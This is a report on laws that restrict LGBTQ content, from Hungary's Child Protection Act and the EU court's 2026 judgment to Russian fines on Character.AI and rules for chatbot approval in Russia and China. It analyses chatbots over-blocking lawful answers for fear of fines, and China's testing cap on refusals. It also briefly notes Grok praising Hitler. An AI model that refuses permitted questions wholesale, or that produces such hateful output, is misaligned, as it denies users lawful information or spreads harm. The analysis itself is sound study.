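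The European Court of Human Rights considered a label of this kind in *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023). Neringa Dangvydė Macatė wrote six fairy tales for children of nine or ten. In one, a princess marries a shoemaker's daughter, and in another, a prince marries a tailor. A Lithuanian university published the book in 2013 but stopped distributing it a few months later, after complaints. The state inspectorate for journalistic ethics then found that the two tales conflicted with a law protecting minors from information that encourages a concept of marriage and family different from the one in Lithuania's constitution and civil code. It recommended a warning that the book could harm children under fourteen. The university resumed sales a year later with the warning on the book. Macatė lost in the Lithuanian courts and died in 2020, and her mother carried on the case.

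All seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber found that Lithuania had violated freedom of expression. The government argued that the tales promoted same-sex families at the expense of others, and that a passage in which the princess and her bride sleep in each other's arms was sexually explicit. The judges rejected both arguments. They concluded that the real aim was to keep children away from stories that treat same-sex relationships as equal to others, and that a state may not pursue that aim at all.

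They also rejected the idea that the label did little harm. It marked the book, with the state's authority, as dangerous for exactly the children it was written for. In a country where prejudice against gay people was common, many parents were likely to believe it. The inspectorate had only made a recommendation, but that did not help Lithuania's case. In December 2024 Lithuania's own Constitutional Court struck down the provision behind the label.

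So how mild a label is depends on the reason for it. A warning about explicit sex or cruelty tells parents of any outlook something they may want to know about the book. Lithuania's warning was based entirely on characters marrying someone of the same sex. Hungary's wrapper has the same basis but gets in the reader's way more, and it shows everyone in the shop what sort of book the customer is buying. The wrapper therefore seems unlikely to pass the test that Lithuania's label failed.

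### Channels and services in other EU states

Hungarian officials had less success enforcing the law on television. In 2022, after viewers complained, the Media Council looked into *Jurassic World: Camp Cretaceous*, a Netflix cartoon in which two girls kiss. Netflix serves Europe from the Netherlands, so the Council could do little except raise the matter with the Dutch regulator. In 2023 the Council decided that channels could show a short advertisement for Budapest Pride only after 10 pm.

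The EU's country-of-origin principle limited Hungary's ability to enforce its law against foreign broadcasters and streaming services. Under the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the member state where a service is established regulates it, and the other states have to let its programmes in. The directive allows two main exceptions. A state may temporarily restrict a foreign service that seriously and repeatedly endangers minors. It may also apply its own stricter rules to a service aimed mostly at its own population, if it can show that the company settled abroad to escape those rules. In both cases the state has to go through the European Commission, which can refuse.

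Hungary's media authority tried the second route against CLT-UFA, the Luxembourg company behind RTL's Hungarian channels. It asked to apply its own rules to a broadcast channel and an on-demand service. *European Commission reaffirms country-of-origin principle* (Lacourt, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed that only Luxembourg's law applied.

A similar rule protects websites and platforms. The E-Commerce Directive lets a member state act against an online service established elsewhere in the EU for reasons such as public policy, which includes the protection of minors. Normally it must first ask the service's home state to act, then notify the home state and the Commission of its plans. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that this exception allows a state to act against a foreign service in a specific case, but not to impose general and abstract rules on a whole category of foreign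 services. Google's and Meta's Irish companies and TikTok had challenged an Austrian law that required large platforms to set up procedures for dealing with allegedly illegal content (Szpunar (2023), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the Court reasoned that the directive exists to remove the obstacles that differing national rules create.

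Hungary's ban on making such content accessible to minors is a general and abstract rule. It could bind a website run from Budapest, but officials would have had to proceed case by case against a website run from Dublin or a chatbot company established there.

People who care about local standards have a fair complaint about this rule, since Hungarian parents can vote out their own government but have no say over the Dutch regulator that supervises what their children watch. Without the rule, however, a service would have to meet up to 27 sets of standards at once. The cheapest way to do that is often to apply the strictest set everywhere, so Hungary's restrictions might have changed what children saw in Spain.

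The rule does not help shops. Netflix could offer Hungarians its television version of *Heartstopper* from the Netherlands, while Líra had to wrap the books it sold in Budapest. Hungary's law burdened the booksellers, museums and teachers whom officials could reach much more than the large foreign companies through which teenagers were more likely to come across the subject.

### The Court of Justice's judgment

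The European Commission began proceedings against Hungary in July 2021, a month after Hungary's parliament passed the Act, and took the case to the Court of Justice at the end of 2022. Fifteen member states and the European Parliament joined the case on the Commission's side. All the Court's judges heard the case together, which they do only for the most important matters. On 21 April 2026, the Court ruled against Hungary on every ground.

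**Free movement of services.** Companies established in one EU member state may offer services in the others. The Act restricted that freedom by limiting the making and distribution of programmes, advertisements and other content. Such a restriction can be lawful if there is a good enough reason for it, and the Court accepted in principle Hungary's two reasons, children's best interests and parents' rights. It added that member states have some latitude to decide what harms minors, since the EU has not set common standards.

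Hungary lost because of how it had used that latitude. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Act treated any portrayal of homosexuality or gender transition as bad for children, whatever the book or programme contained. That amounts to preferring some identities and orientations to others, which EU law forbids. The Court also pointed out that a state can protect minors from unsuitable programmes without such discrimination, so a rating system that treats a gay kiss and a straight kiss alike would be lawful.

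The Court found that the Act violated the Charter of Fundamental Rights' ban on discrimination and its protections for private and family life and freedom of expression. The Charter lets states place proportionate limits on such rights, but they must leave the core of each right, its "essence", intact. The judges held that Hungary had damaged the essence of these rights, so no benefit to children or parents could have justified the Act.

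This reasoning is stricter than that of the European Court of Human Rights in the *Bayev* case against Russia, which turned partly on the government's failure to produce evidence of harm. In *Opinion of Advocate General Ćapeta* (2025), Tamara Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice, had similarly said that Hungary offered no proof that seeing the ordinary lives of gay and transgender people endangers children. In the judges' view, even a study showing harm could not justify a law of this kind, because the fault lies in treating a group of people as harmful in themselves. A supporter of the Act could object that this settles a question of fact by definition. The reply is that the Act did not address that question either, since it applied to every portrayal regardless of content.

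The Court also found a breach of human dignity, which it had not done in any earlier case, according to De Groot's *Hungary’s anti-LGBTI law and EU values* (2026). Its reasons included the Act's title, which put gay and transgender people alongside "paedophile offenders". The judges thought this was likely to encourage hatred against them, and held that the Act as a whole helped make them socially invisible.

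The last ground concerns data protection and has nothing to do with homosexuality. The Act had also widened access to the criminal records of people convicted of sexual offences against children. The Court accepted that such access can be lawful, but found that Hungary had not defined precisely enough who could see the records and under what conditions.

Article 2 of the EU Treaty lists the values on which the Union rests, among them human dignity, equality, the rule of law and the rights of minorities. Lawyers had been waiting for the Court to settle whether a member state could breach Article 2 itself, separately from any more specific rule. The Court held that it can, if the breach is "manifest and particularly serious". It reasoned that a country must respect these values to enjoy the rights of membership, and cannot drop them once it has joined. Ćapeta had proposed a different test,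 under which a state breaches Article 2 when it negates one of the values altogether.

Hungary defended the Act by citing its national identity, which the Treaty obliges the Union to respect. The judges held that national identity cannot justify a law that contradicts the Union's founding values. They found that the Act violated dignity, equality and human rights, including the rights of minorities. Sorbán writes that it violated every core value in Article 2, but the Court's summary does not include democracy or the rule of law among the values violated.

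### The charge that the Court overreached

Conservative critics saw the judgment as political. In *EU Court Blocks Hungary’s Restrictions on LGBT Content for Children*, The European Conservative calls it a significant overreach into the affairs of a sovereign state and suggests that ideology lay behind the legal reasoning. It cites Orbán's 2022 argument that the dispute was only about whether schools or parents have authority over children's sex education, never about adults. Rodrigo Ballester of the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a Budapest college with close ties to Orbán's camp, said that the EU had become a "liberal autocracy". The magazine also questions the timing, since the Court ruled nine days after Orbán lost an election and an earlier ruling might have helped him.

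Section 6/A of the Child Protection Act bound parents too, which weakens the parents' rights argument. The section protected only the convictions of parents who agreed with the government.

A better legal objection concerns Article 2 alone. Article 7 of the Treaty already provides a procedure for dealing with states that breach the Union's values, and it leaves the decision to the governments of the other member states. They can suspend a country's voting rights, but only if all of them agree that the breach is serious and persistent. Arguably, the governments that signed the Treaty made this difficult on purpose and did not mean judges to enforce words as broad as "dignity" and "pluralism" outside that procedure. Sorbán expects the consequences to reach well beyond Hungary, because if judges can enforce Article 2 alone, a state has to respect the values even in laws that have no other connection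 with the EU.

The objection has some merit, because the Court's own limit, that a breach must be manifest and particularly serious, leaves a lot to its judgement. De Groot notes that many questions remain about when the limit applies. But even without the finding on Article 2, Hungary would have lost on services and on the Charter, and would have had to change the same provisions.

### What the new government has changed

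Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party won two thirds of the seats in parliament. Magyar had said little about LGBTQ rights during the campaign. After winning, he said that everyone could live with whomever they loved as long as they broke no laws and harmed nobody, and he defended Pride marches as a matter of free assembly (Pollet, *EU top court strikes down Hungary’s anti-LGBTQ+ rules*, 2026). He took office in May. That month his justice minister said that Hungary would have to change its rules because of the judgment, and the government put a bill before parliament on 14 September (B.T., *Ungarsk regering vil rulle anti-LGBTQ+-lov tilbage efter EU-dom*, 2026). The government also had financial reasons to change the law. The Commission could have gone back to the Court to ask for penalties, and Euronews' *Hungary moves to amend controversial child protection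 law* (2026) reported that the change could help release EU funds.

Parliament passed the bill on 13 October by 139 votes to 51. The law no longer forbids "portrayal" or "promotion" of sexual and gender diversity. It now aims to shield under-18s from anything that can "seriously impair" their physical, intellectual, emotional or moral development. Fidesz voted against the bill and accused the government of "neutering" the law under EU pressure (Hürriyet Daily News, *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation*, 2026). Szilvia Gyurkó, a state secretary, said the aim was to stop linking child protection to sexual orientation or gender identity "in any way" (Meduza, *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions*, 2026).

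The new wording is neutral but vague, and it resembles the advertising rule under which officials fined Coca-Cola in 2019. An official who believed that a picture of two men kissing harms a child's moral development could try the same argument again. The word "seriously" makes that argument harder to make, and the April judgment should make it harder still, since a Hungarian court would have to interpret the clause in light of that judgment.

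Other parts of Orbán's programme are still in force, and rights groups want the government to review them. Since 2020 Hungary has refused to legally recognise transgender people's gender. In March 2025 Orbán's majority tied the law on public assembly to section 6/A. This allowed the police to ban Pride, but thousands of people marched in Budapest that summer anyway. De Groot concludes that the ban breaches Article 2 as well. Because the ban depends on section 6/A, it should lose most of its content now that the section no longer mentions homosexuality, but Orbán also changed the constitution to support the ban.

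The wrapping decree is still in force, although the ban it was meant to carry out is not. The government could repeal the decree without asking parliament, and early on it promised something close to that. At the opening of a book festival on 11 June, the culture minister, Zoltán Tarr, announced an end to unjustified wrapping (Koncsek (2026), *Bomba a Könyvhéten*). In September two publishers' associations learned from the press that the government would wait after all (Népszava's *Ígéretével ellentétben kivár a kormány a könyvfóliázás eltörlésével* (2026)). Magyar said in October that he did not consider the wrapping of children's books a particularly important question. Háttér Society, the Hungarian rights group, answered that the decree stigmatises people and should be repealed (RTL's *Magyar Péter nem tartja fontosnak a könyvek fóliázását, a Háttér Társaság vitatja* (2026)).

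The decree was still in force at the end of October. According to *Magyar Péter szerint a fóliák tűntek el, a könyvesboltok szerint a könyvek* (Budai, 2026), Magyar was by then saying that the wrappers had vanished from the shops, and booksellers replied that the books had vanished. On 23 November Tarr's ministry announced that it would keep another promise to the book trade by abolishing fixed prices for new books. *Döntött a kormány az új könyvek kötelező árkötöttségének megszüntetéséről* (Ancsy, 2026) reproduces the ministry's statement at length, and the statement does not mention wrapping.

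## Fines and removal orders applied to chatbots

Russian courts fined Character Technologies, a California chatbot company, three times in 2026. The company developed Character.AI, where people chat with characters based on real or imaginary people. Users create the characters, give them personalities and publish them for others to talk to, as Giella (2026) explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. A user typically writes the character's name, description and greeting, which other users can see. The model writes the replies, which normally only the person chatting can see.

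### The three fines

On 10 March 2026 a court fined Character.AI 3.5 million roubles for failing to remove material. Six days later the authorities filed a protocol against the company for LGBT propaganda without disclosing its basis. In April the Tagansky District Court fined the company 7.5 million roubles on two protocols. According to Urania Institute's *Moscow Court Fines Character.AI 7.5 Million Roubles*, one was under Part 4 of Article 6.21 (propaganda among minors online) and the other under Part 2 of Article 13.41 (failure to remove material).

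The court did not say which material it objected to, how it had divided the total of 7.5 million roubles between the two charges, or why the total was so high. The possible range was 2.8 million to 9 million roubles. Most accounts put the maximum for the propaganda charge at 5 million, which would make the maximum for the removal charge 4 million. If so, the court imposed at least 3.5 million for propaganda and at least 2.5 million for the failure to remove.

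On 12 August the Tagansky court fined the developer of Character.AI 1.25 million roubles for spreading information about drugs, under Part 3 of Article 6.13 (Interfax, *Разработчик ИИ Character.Ai оштрафован на 1,2 млн рублей за пропаганду наркотиков*, 2026). *Разработчика ИИ-чатбота Character AI оштрафовали за пропаганду наркотиков* (Gertsen, 2026) adds that the chatbot had spread information on making and using banned substances, and that the company had refused to delete it. Interfax and RIA Novosti both quoted the judge, but neither mentions a refusal, and the charge of spreading information would not require one.

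The three fines total 12.25 million roubles, or about $150,000 at August's exchange rate. As of early December, there was no known appeal by the company or Russian block on Character.AI.

The company had already filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a firm called Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the brand, the apps and the AI models, at more than $32 million. The sale still needs court approval, and the hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. The announcement does not mention Russia. The fines amount to less than half a per cent of the bid.

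In American bankruptcy sales, the buyer usually doesn't take on the seller's debts. If Character Technologies sold its models this way, the Russian fines would stay with the company, while the models that may have produced the offending text would keep running under a new owner.

### Characters or answers?

The April fine may concern characters that users wrote, text that the model generated, or both. The charge of failing to remove content makes characters somewhat more likely. Article 13.41 applies when the owner of a site or other resource fails to delete "information or an internet page", in the wording of Bernama's *Moscow Court Fines Telegram US$432,700 for Failing to Remove Prohibited Content* (2026). Roskomnadzor can name a published character in a demand and the company can delete it, whereas a reply in a private chat is much harder to find and name.

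The propaganda charge fits either explanation, because the company need not have written the text itself. Russian courts have used the charge against companies that only carried other people's work, such as Wildberries, which was selling a book about lesbians.

Roskomnadzor gave a ground in the Roblox case, but other chatbot companies can learn almost nothing from the April ruling. Depending on whether the court objected to characters or to the model's replies, they need either to screen what users publish, much as a social network does, or to change what the model writes.

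### Other AI services in Russia

Russia has acted against AI services other than Character.AI, but it is unclear whether it has tried to block ChatGPT. On 6 September 2026, people in 27 Russian regions began reporting that they could not open ChatGPT. The technology site Comss tested access from five points in Russia. Each time, the connection to chatgpt.com broke off before the request reached OpenAI's servers, while other OpenAI addresses still worked. The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that a block might have begun, but BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reported that access returned within hours. The outage may have been a trial of a block or a technical fault. OpenAI does not list Russia among the countries where it supports the service, so it has less to lose there than a company that sells to Russians.

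In October a Moscow court banned a site that used AI to "undress" people in photographs. Roskomnadzor had found the site, which relied on foreign services, and asked the court for the ban, according to Moscow 24's *Суд в Москве запретил раздевать россиян на фото через нейросеть* (2026). Most people would probably welcome the ban. It restricted what a program does for anyone who asks, whereas a removal demand covers specific pictures or pages that already exist.

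### The Turkish order against Grok

A Turkish court had already issued an order against chatbot-written text. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag its account. In July 2025 prosecutors in Ankara accused it of insulting President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, which is a crime in Turkey, as well as the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. On 9 July a court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, citing public order. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish scholar of internet law, said the order covered about 50 posts.

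The Turkish order did not concern homosexuality, but it shows what an ordinary removal order can cover. Each post had its own address on X, so X could hide it from users in Turkey just as it could hide a post written by a person. Hiding 50 posts did not affect Grok's later replies or what it told people in private chats. Grok also praised Hitler in English that week, and xAI responded by deleting posts and changing the chatbot's instructions.

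### Distribution and the speaker

The Russian definition of dissemination requires that material reach an indefinite circle of people. Grok's posts did, and so does a published character on Character.AI, but a private chatbot reply has only one reader.

The best argument for treating a chatbot's private reply as dissemination is that the company offers the service to everybody. A recorded telephone message is also available to everybody, and it would be odd to call it private because it reaches one caller at a time. But every caller hears the same recording, whereas a chatbot's reply depends on what the user asked. In that respect the chatbot is more like a librarian answering questions at a desk, and few people would call each of those conversations a publication. This distinction would probably not protect a company in a Russian court, given the earlier cases over private correspondence.

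An official can see a chatbot's private replies only by asking it questions or obtaining records of its conversations. An official who asks the questions helps create the evidence, because a persistent user can get many chatbots to produce almost any sentence. Obtaining the records raises the privacy problem that the European Court of Human Rights found in *Klimova*.

It is also unclear who is speaking, since up to four parties contribute to a reply on a service like Character.AI: the user who asks, the user who created the character, the operator and the developer. The model can't be fined. Holding the developer responsible makes some sense, because it trained the model and is best placed to change it. But if another company runs the service, the developer may never see the system prompt or the conversations, and the operator is the site's owner under Article 13.41. Character Technologies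 was both developer and operator, so the Russian cases did not test the difference.

Users could also be fined. A Russian who publishes a gay character, or copies a chatbot's answer into a public post, has spread the material in the ordinary sense.

### What it means to remove an answer

A company can delete a published character, a saved conversation or a public link to one, but not an answer that the model hasn't generated yet. The same opinion may appear in other answers many times a day, even if the exact wording of the offending answer never does.

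Russia's system depends on officials naming what they want removed. In April 2026 a Moscow court ruled that content on the website YaPlakal was illegal because it insulted people based on nationality and race. Roskomnadzor did not add the site to its register of banned material, saying the ruling had not identified the prohibited content, according to Meduza's *Russia’s internet regulator declines to block ‘YaPlakal’ site* (2026). A demand that a chatbot company remove "answers approving of same-sex relationships" would have the same defect, because it would describe a class of possible text, most of it not yet written.

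### How the service knows that a user is a minor

A company that excluded children would still be subject to the Russian law, but the possible fines would be lower and neutral descriptions would, on paper, be legal. The April charge was for propaganda among minors.

In October 2025, Character Technologies said that by 25 November it would identify users under 18 and bar them from its main product, open-ended conversations with chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The Kentucky Attorney General said in a complaint against the company that this was not a complete ban, because minors could still use other features, such as Stories. Nobody has said whether the material in the Russian case dated from before or after the change. If it came later, the court may have had these other features in mind, or may have assumed that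 children use any public website.

A service can check age by asking for a date of birth, but a child can invent one. It can estimate age from how someone writes, but it will mistake some adults for children and some children for adults. Asking for an identity document or a face scan is more reliable, but it ties a name to a record of private questions. That record could be dangerous for a gay Russian, because Russia's Supreme Court has declared the "LGBT movement" extremist.

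Russian officials have not settled on a method either. In October 2026 Roskomnadzor denied proposing to make social networks check their users' ages, according to Moscow 24's *РКН опроверг предложение о запрете детям до 14 лет пользоваться Сетью* (2026).

### Whether Hungary's rules reach a chatbot

Hungary's 2021 rules for particular trades hardly fit a chatbot. The broadcasting rules apply to programmes that a channel selects and schedules, which a chatbot does not have. The advertising rules would cover an answer only if someone had paid for it to promote a product. The wrapping decree, which is still in force, concerns goods in shops, so it could apply to a printed storybook written with a chatbot but not to the same story on a screen.

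The wording of the general ban in section 6/A covered a chatbot's answers until parliament rewrote it in October 2026. The new wording, on content that can "seriously impair" a child's development, could also cover them.

A developer in another EU country had a further defence. EU law defines an online service as one normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the individual request of the person who receives it. A chatbot fits this definition better than many websites do, so the rule against general and abstract obligations would have protected a chatbot company established in Ireland. The rule would not have protected a company with no establishment in the EU, though Hungary would have had trouble collecting a fine from such a company.

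Since the Court of Justice's April judgment, Hungary could not lawfully revive the old ban even for chatbots run from Budapest.

### The instruments and their nearest counterparts

The table pairs each Russian or Hungarian method of enforcement with its closest equivalent for a chatbot.

| Instrument | Nearest counterpart for a chatbot | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removal demand | Deleting a character, a saved chat or a shared link | The model can write the same thing again for the next user |
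| Fine | A fine on the developer or operator | It is unclear what counts as one offence: an answer, a conversation or the model's general tendency |
| Duty to monitor | Checking questions and answers before the user sees the reply | A social network checks what people publish, but a chatbot company would be reading private conversations |
| Blocking | Blocking the website and app | It removes every lawful use as well, and does not reach copies of a model that people run on their own computers |
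| Broadcast hour | Closing certain subjects during the day | Late hours work because young children are usually in bed, but a teenager can ask a chatbot anything at midnight |
| Age label | An age rating for the app, or a warning before an answer | Somebody rates a film after watching it, but nobody has read an answer that does not exist yet |
| Closed packaging | Hiding an answer until the user confirms their age | A wrapper keeps a book from passers-by, while a chatbot's user has asked for the answer |

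Blocking carries over best, because it does not depend on what any answer contains. It is also the crudest of the seven.

The duty to monitor in Article 13.50 binds only the owners of social networks. Parliament would probably have to extend it before a court could apply it to chatbots in general. Character.AI, however, already looks a little like a social network, because its users publish characters for one another.

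### From one answer to the model's behaviour

Suppose Roskomnadzor sends a developer a screenshot of the developer's chatbot telling a user that a gay couple's marriage is as good as any other, and demands that the answer be removed. The developer deletes the conversation and reports that it has complied. An hour later an official types the same question and gets the same opinion in different words, because deleting the conversation did not change the model.

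The developer could reply that the chatbot's new answer is new material and needs a new demand. That argument is reasonable on a literal reading of Article 13.41, but it does not help under Article 6.21, which requires no demand. The authorities could therefore take the new answer straight to court, and do so again the next day. Because the fines stop only when the chatbot stops giving that answer, a demand to remove one answer becomes, in practice, a demand to change how the model behaves.

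Roblox has already accepted something similar. *Russia Backs Down on Roblox Ban After Children's Complaints* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that when Russia lifted its block in June, the digital ministry said the company had added more child-protection measures and pledged to keep combating "undesirable content". Because the pledge covers future material, Roblox could not fulfil it just by deleting a list of items.

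An official who orders a website to delete a page decides how much is removed, but a chatbot company has to decide that itself. It could stop the model from comparing gay and straight marriages, or from discussing same-sex couples at all. It might also block advice for a gay teenager whose parents have just found out, or any mention of Tchaikovsky's love letters to men. A wider rule makes a fine less likely but causes more over-blocking, the loss of lawful answers along with forbidden ones. The April ruling gives a company no reason to choose a narrower rule, because the court never said what Character.AI had done wrong.

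## Approval before release and government contracts

A state can act before a chatbot gives an answer it dislikes by requiring prior approval, an official check that a model must pass before it is released, gains a certain status or enters a certain market. It can also set conditions when it buys a model. Neither propaganda law gave officials such powers over AI. Russia has begun to create them in a separate law, and China already has them. The United Arab Emirates and the United States have tried to use their position as customers to shape models.

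### Russia's "sovereign" and "national" models

On 26 July 2026 Putin signed Law 243-FZ, Russia's first law devoted to AI. It covers large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers set during training. That threshold is low compared with the models businesses now use, which have three billion or more, according to *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Denuo.

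The law creates two categories of approved model, "sovereign" and "national". Another law firm's guide, Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), lists three conditions that apply to both:

- The developer must be a Russian company. Russian public authorities, or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship, must control more than half of the votes in it.
- The data centres that process users' questions and store the data must be in Russia and have a Russian owner.
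- The model must have official confirmation that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

A Russian company must carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development and be able to repeat the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components if they have an open-source licence. Denuo mentions Qwen and DeepSeek, two families of Chinese models that Russian businesses already build on. In June, an industry source told the news outlet RBC that the model from Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, would count as sovereign and Yandex's as national, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026).

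A model must meet the values requirement to obtain the status. It needs neither status to operate in Russia, and the law doesn't ban models that would fail the check. An American company can't obtain the status, regardless of what its chatbot says about marriage, but it could own a minority share in a Russian developer that does.

The status gives developers state support, access to government data for training, and permission to train on publicly available copyrighted works without the owners' consent. It may also bring customers, because the government can reserve some uses for sovereign and national models. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), other models already in use in a reserved sector on 1 March 2027 may remain in use until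 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

The effect of the values check on ordinary users depends on that list of reserved uses. If the list contains only tax databases and power stations, few people will notice the check. If it contains schools, clinics and libraries, most Russians will regularly use a model that the state has checked, and a developer that fails the check will lose much of its market even if its product is not banned.

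### What the government has still to decide

*Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026), in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, calls the law a framework document. The government must still decide how a developer obtains either status, how the values check will work and which uses to reserve. The law provides for liability but sets no penalties. A draft resolution would make the digital ministry the main regulator.

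The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. According to Pepeliaev Group, the provisions on the two categories and their developers take effect on 1 March 2027. For that date, sl.legal lists the developers' obligations and the copyright rule, but not the categories. On either account, those developers have no duties under the law yet.

The values check will be the hardest part to write, because someone has to turn the 17 values in the November 2022 decree into questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers. It is easy to mark an answer to whether a gay couple's marriage is as good as any other, since a plain yes already breaches Article 6.21. But people far more often ask chatbots questions like whether a mother of three should take a job in another city, and those answers are harder to mark.

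Officials still describe the check as a future requirement. In early November Alexander Zhuravsky, a deputy department head in Putin's administration, said that Russia aimed to test models against traditional values and that the law should require this (Tatar-inform's *В АП заявили о планах проверять ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026)). The law had contained a version of that requirement since July. He may have meant that the procedure for the check was still missing, or that the requirement should cover more models.

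### What parliament dropped

The digital ministry's first draft, published in mid-March, went much further. It included a third category, "trusted" models, with stricter requirements than the other two. It also proposed banning cross-border AI services, setting rules on liability for what a model produces, and requiring labels on AI-generated content. Large companies and business associations objected, and a presidential council on civil law found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code.

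The ban on cross-border services mattered most for foreign chatbots, and it may return. In June, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that the drafters had moved cross-border models and liability to future subordinate acts, which officials can adopt without a new vote in parliament.

Companies also raised questions about the reference to traditional values, but it remained in the law as a condition of the status. "Consideration and respect" for those values is also one of the law's general principles of AI regulation. This principle does not require OpenAI or anyone else to do anything specific, but officials can cite it when they write the subordinate acts.

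### A model for schools

Schools may be among the first places where a sovereign model reaches the public. In November the education minister, Sergei Kravtsov, promised pupils the country's "first sovereign" AI model before the end of the school year. He said it would give "verified, reliable information" and that experts would test it before schools used it. According to The Moscow Times' *«Такой нет в мире»* (2026), he did not name its maker, its cost or an exact date. The ministry plans to recommend the model as a supplement to ordinary teaching. In guidelines from September, it told schools not to let children in the first four years use AI on their own, and to allow it in years five to nine only under a teacher's supervision.

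Nearly all the users of such a model would be under 18, so the stricter Article 6.21.2 would apply to almost everything it wrote, and even a neutral answer about same-sex couples could be unlawful.

On 2 December Boris Rapoport, an official in the presidential administration, told a congress of political consultants that the state must build into AI the ideology it wants to promote. Vedomosti put the remark in its headline. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that he wanted this done quickly and said that over half of Russian AI users depend on foreign models.

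Putin had given the reason a week earlier, when he said that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly suggests those values to millions of people and shapes their minds (Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Путин указал на опасность обученной на чужих ценностях ИИ-модели* (2026)). The worry is partly reasonable, because developers in California do make choices that affect how a chatbot talks about family or religion, and a user in Kazan has no say in them and usually cannot see them. But Rapoport's remedy would give those choices to a government that fines people who disagree with it, and the user still could not see them.

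Putin also said that one model can pass its preferences to another of similar design through training data. If he is right, the national category has a weakness for the Kremlin, because a developer may start from a foreign model and inherit its leanings. A national model based on Qwen would start with whatever its Chinese makers had trained into it, and they have their own list of political requirements to meet.

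### China's question banks

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services regulate these services directly, and supporting technical documents supply the practical detail, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. An early version of that detail appeared in February 2024 and is available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Since 1 November 2025, developers have followed a full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, set out in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China.

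The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes any popular chatbot. Its stated purpose is to support testing these services and registering them with the authorities. The "T" in its number means it is recommended rather than compulsory, but a company that needs to register has little reason to ignore it. DeepSeek, Baidu and the cloud companies of Alibaba and Huawei helped to draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

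An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining social stability and promoting obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest concern business offences, the rights of individuals, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

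The developer has to write its own exam under these headings and keep it up to date, adding to its questions at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspect keywords, with weekly updates. The main thresholds are these:

| What the tester checks | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | None | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% free of illegal or "unhealthy" content |
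| Training data, scanned by software | None | 10% of the data | 98% free of it |
| Answers to questions designed to draw out the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The restrictions begin with the training data. A developer must sample each source, such as a website, before collecting from it, and exclude the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The developer must sample the data again after collection and repeat the safety assessment after every important update to the model. Once the service is running, the developer must also suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

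It is hard to say how strictly officials enforce these requirements. The standard's English translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say it is unclear how enforceable the tougher measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so fast.

Homosexuality is not on the list of 31 risks, and sexual orientation is not among the named grounds of discrimination, which include gender, age, health and occupation. Each list ends with a catch-all entry, the first for other content that the law prohibits and the second for other types of discrimination. The standard would therefore allow a cautious developer to classify a love story about two women as "obscenity" and a more liberal developer to classify an insult to them as discrimination.

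### Why the cap on refusals matters

Russian courts punish companies only for saying too much, and no Russian authority will object if a company that fears a fine makes its chatbot refuse every question that mentions gay people. In China, a chatbot that refused questions on every politically sensitive subject would fail testing, because it may refuse at most 15 of the 300 test questions it should answer, even if it refuses all 300 that it should refuse.

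The bank of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. A nervous company would most want its chatbot to avoid these subjects. Simple keyword blocking isn't enough, because a filter that stopped every question mentioning the Communist Party would also stop questions the model should answer, such as when the party was founded.

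The 90 per cent test has a similar effect. It applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a developer can't pass by adding a strong filter to a model that often produces forbidden content. The model itself has to produce acceptable text about the Party, Tibet or the Korean War. Developers usually achieve this by fine-tuning it on examples of acceptable answers.

The cap on refusals thus encourages developers to reframe answers rather than withhold them. This serves users well on most questions. Somebody who asks about the Great Leap Forward for a school essay gets a few paragraphs instead of a refusal. Over-blocking now counts against the developer in the assessment, whereas Russian law does nothing to discourage it. On contested subjects, a fluent answer with the official emphasis can be worse than a refusal, because users who are refused an answer know that something is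 missing and can look elsewhere. The standard adds to this risk by calling for answers that conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", since censorship of the news partly shapes mainstream perception. Testing is needed to establish how far Chinese chatbots reframe their answers.

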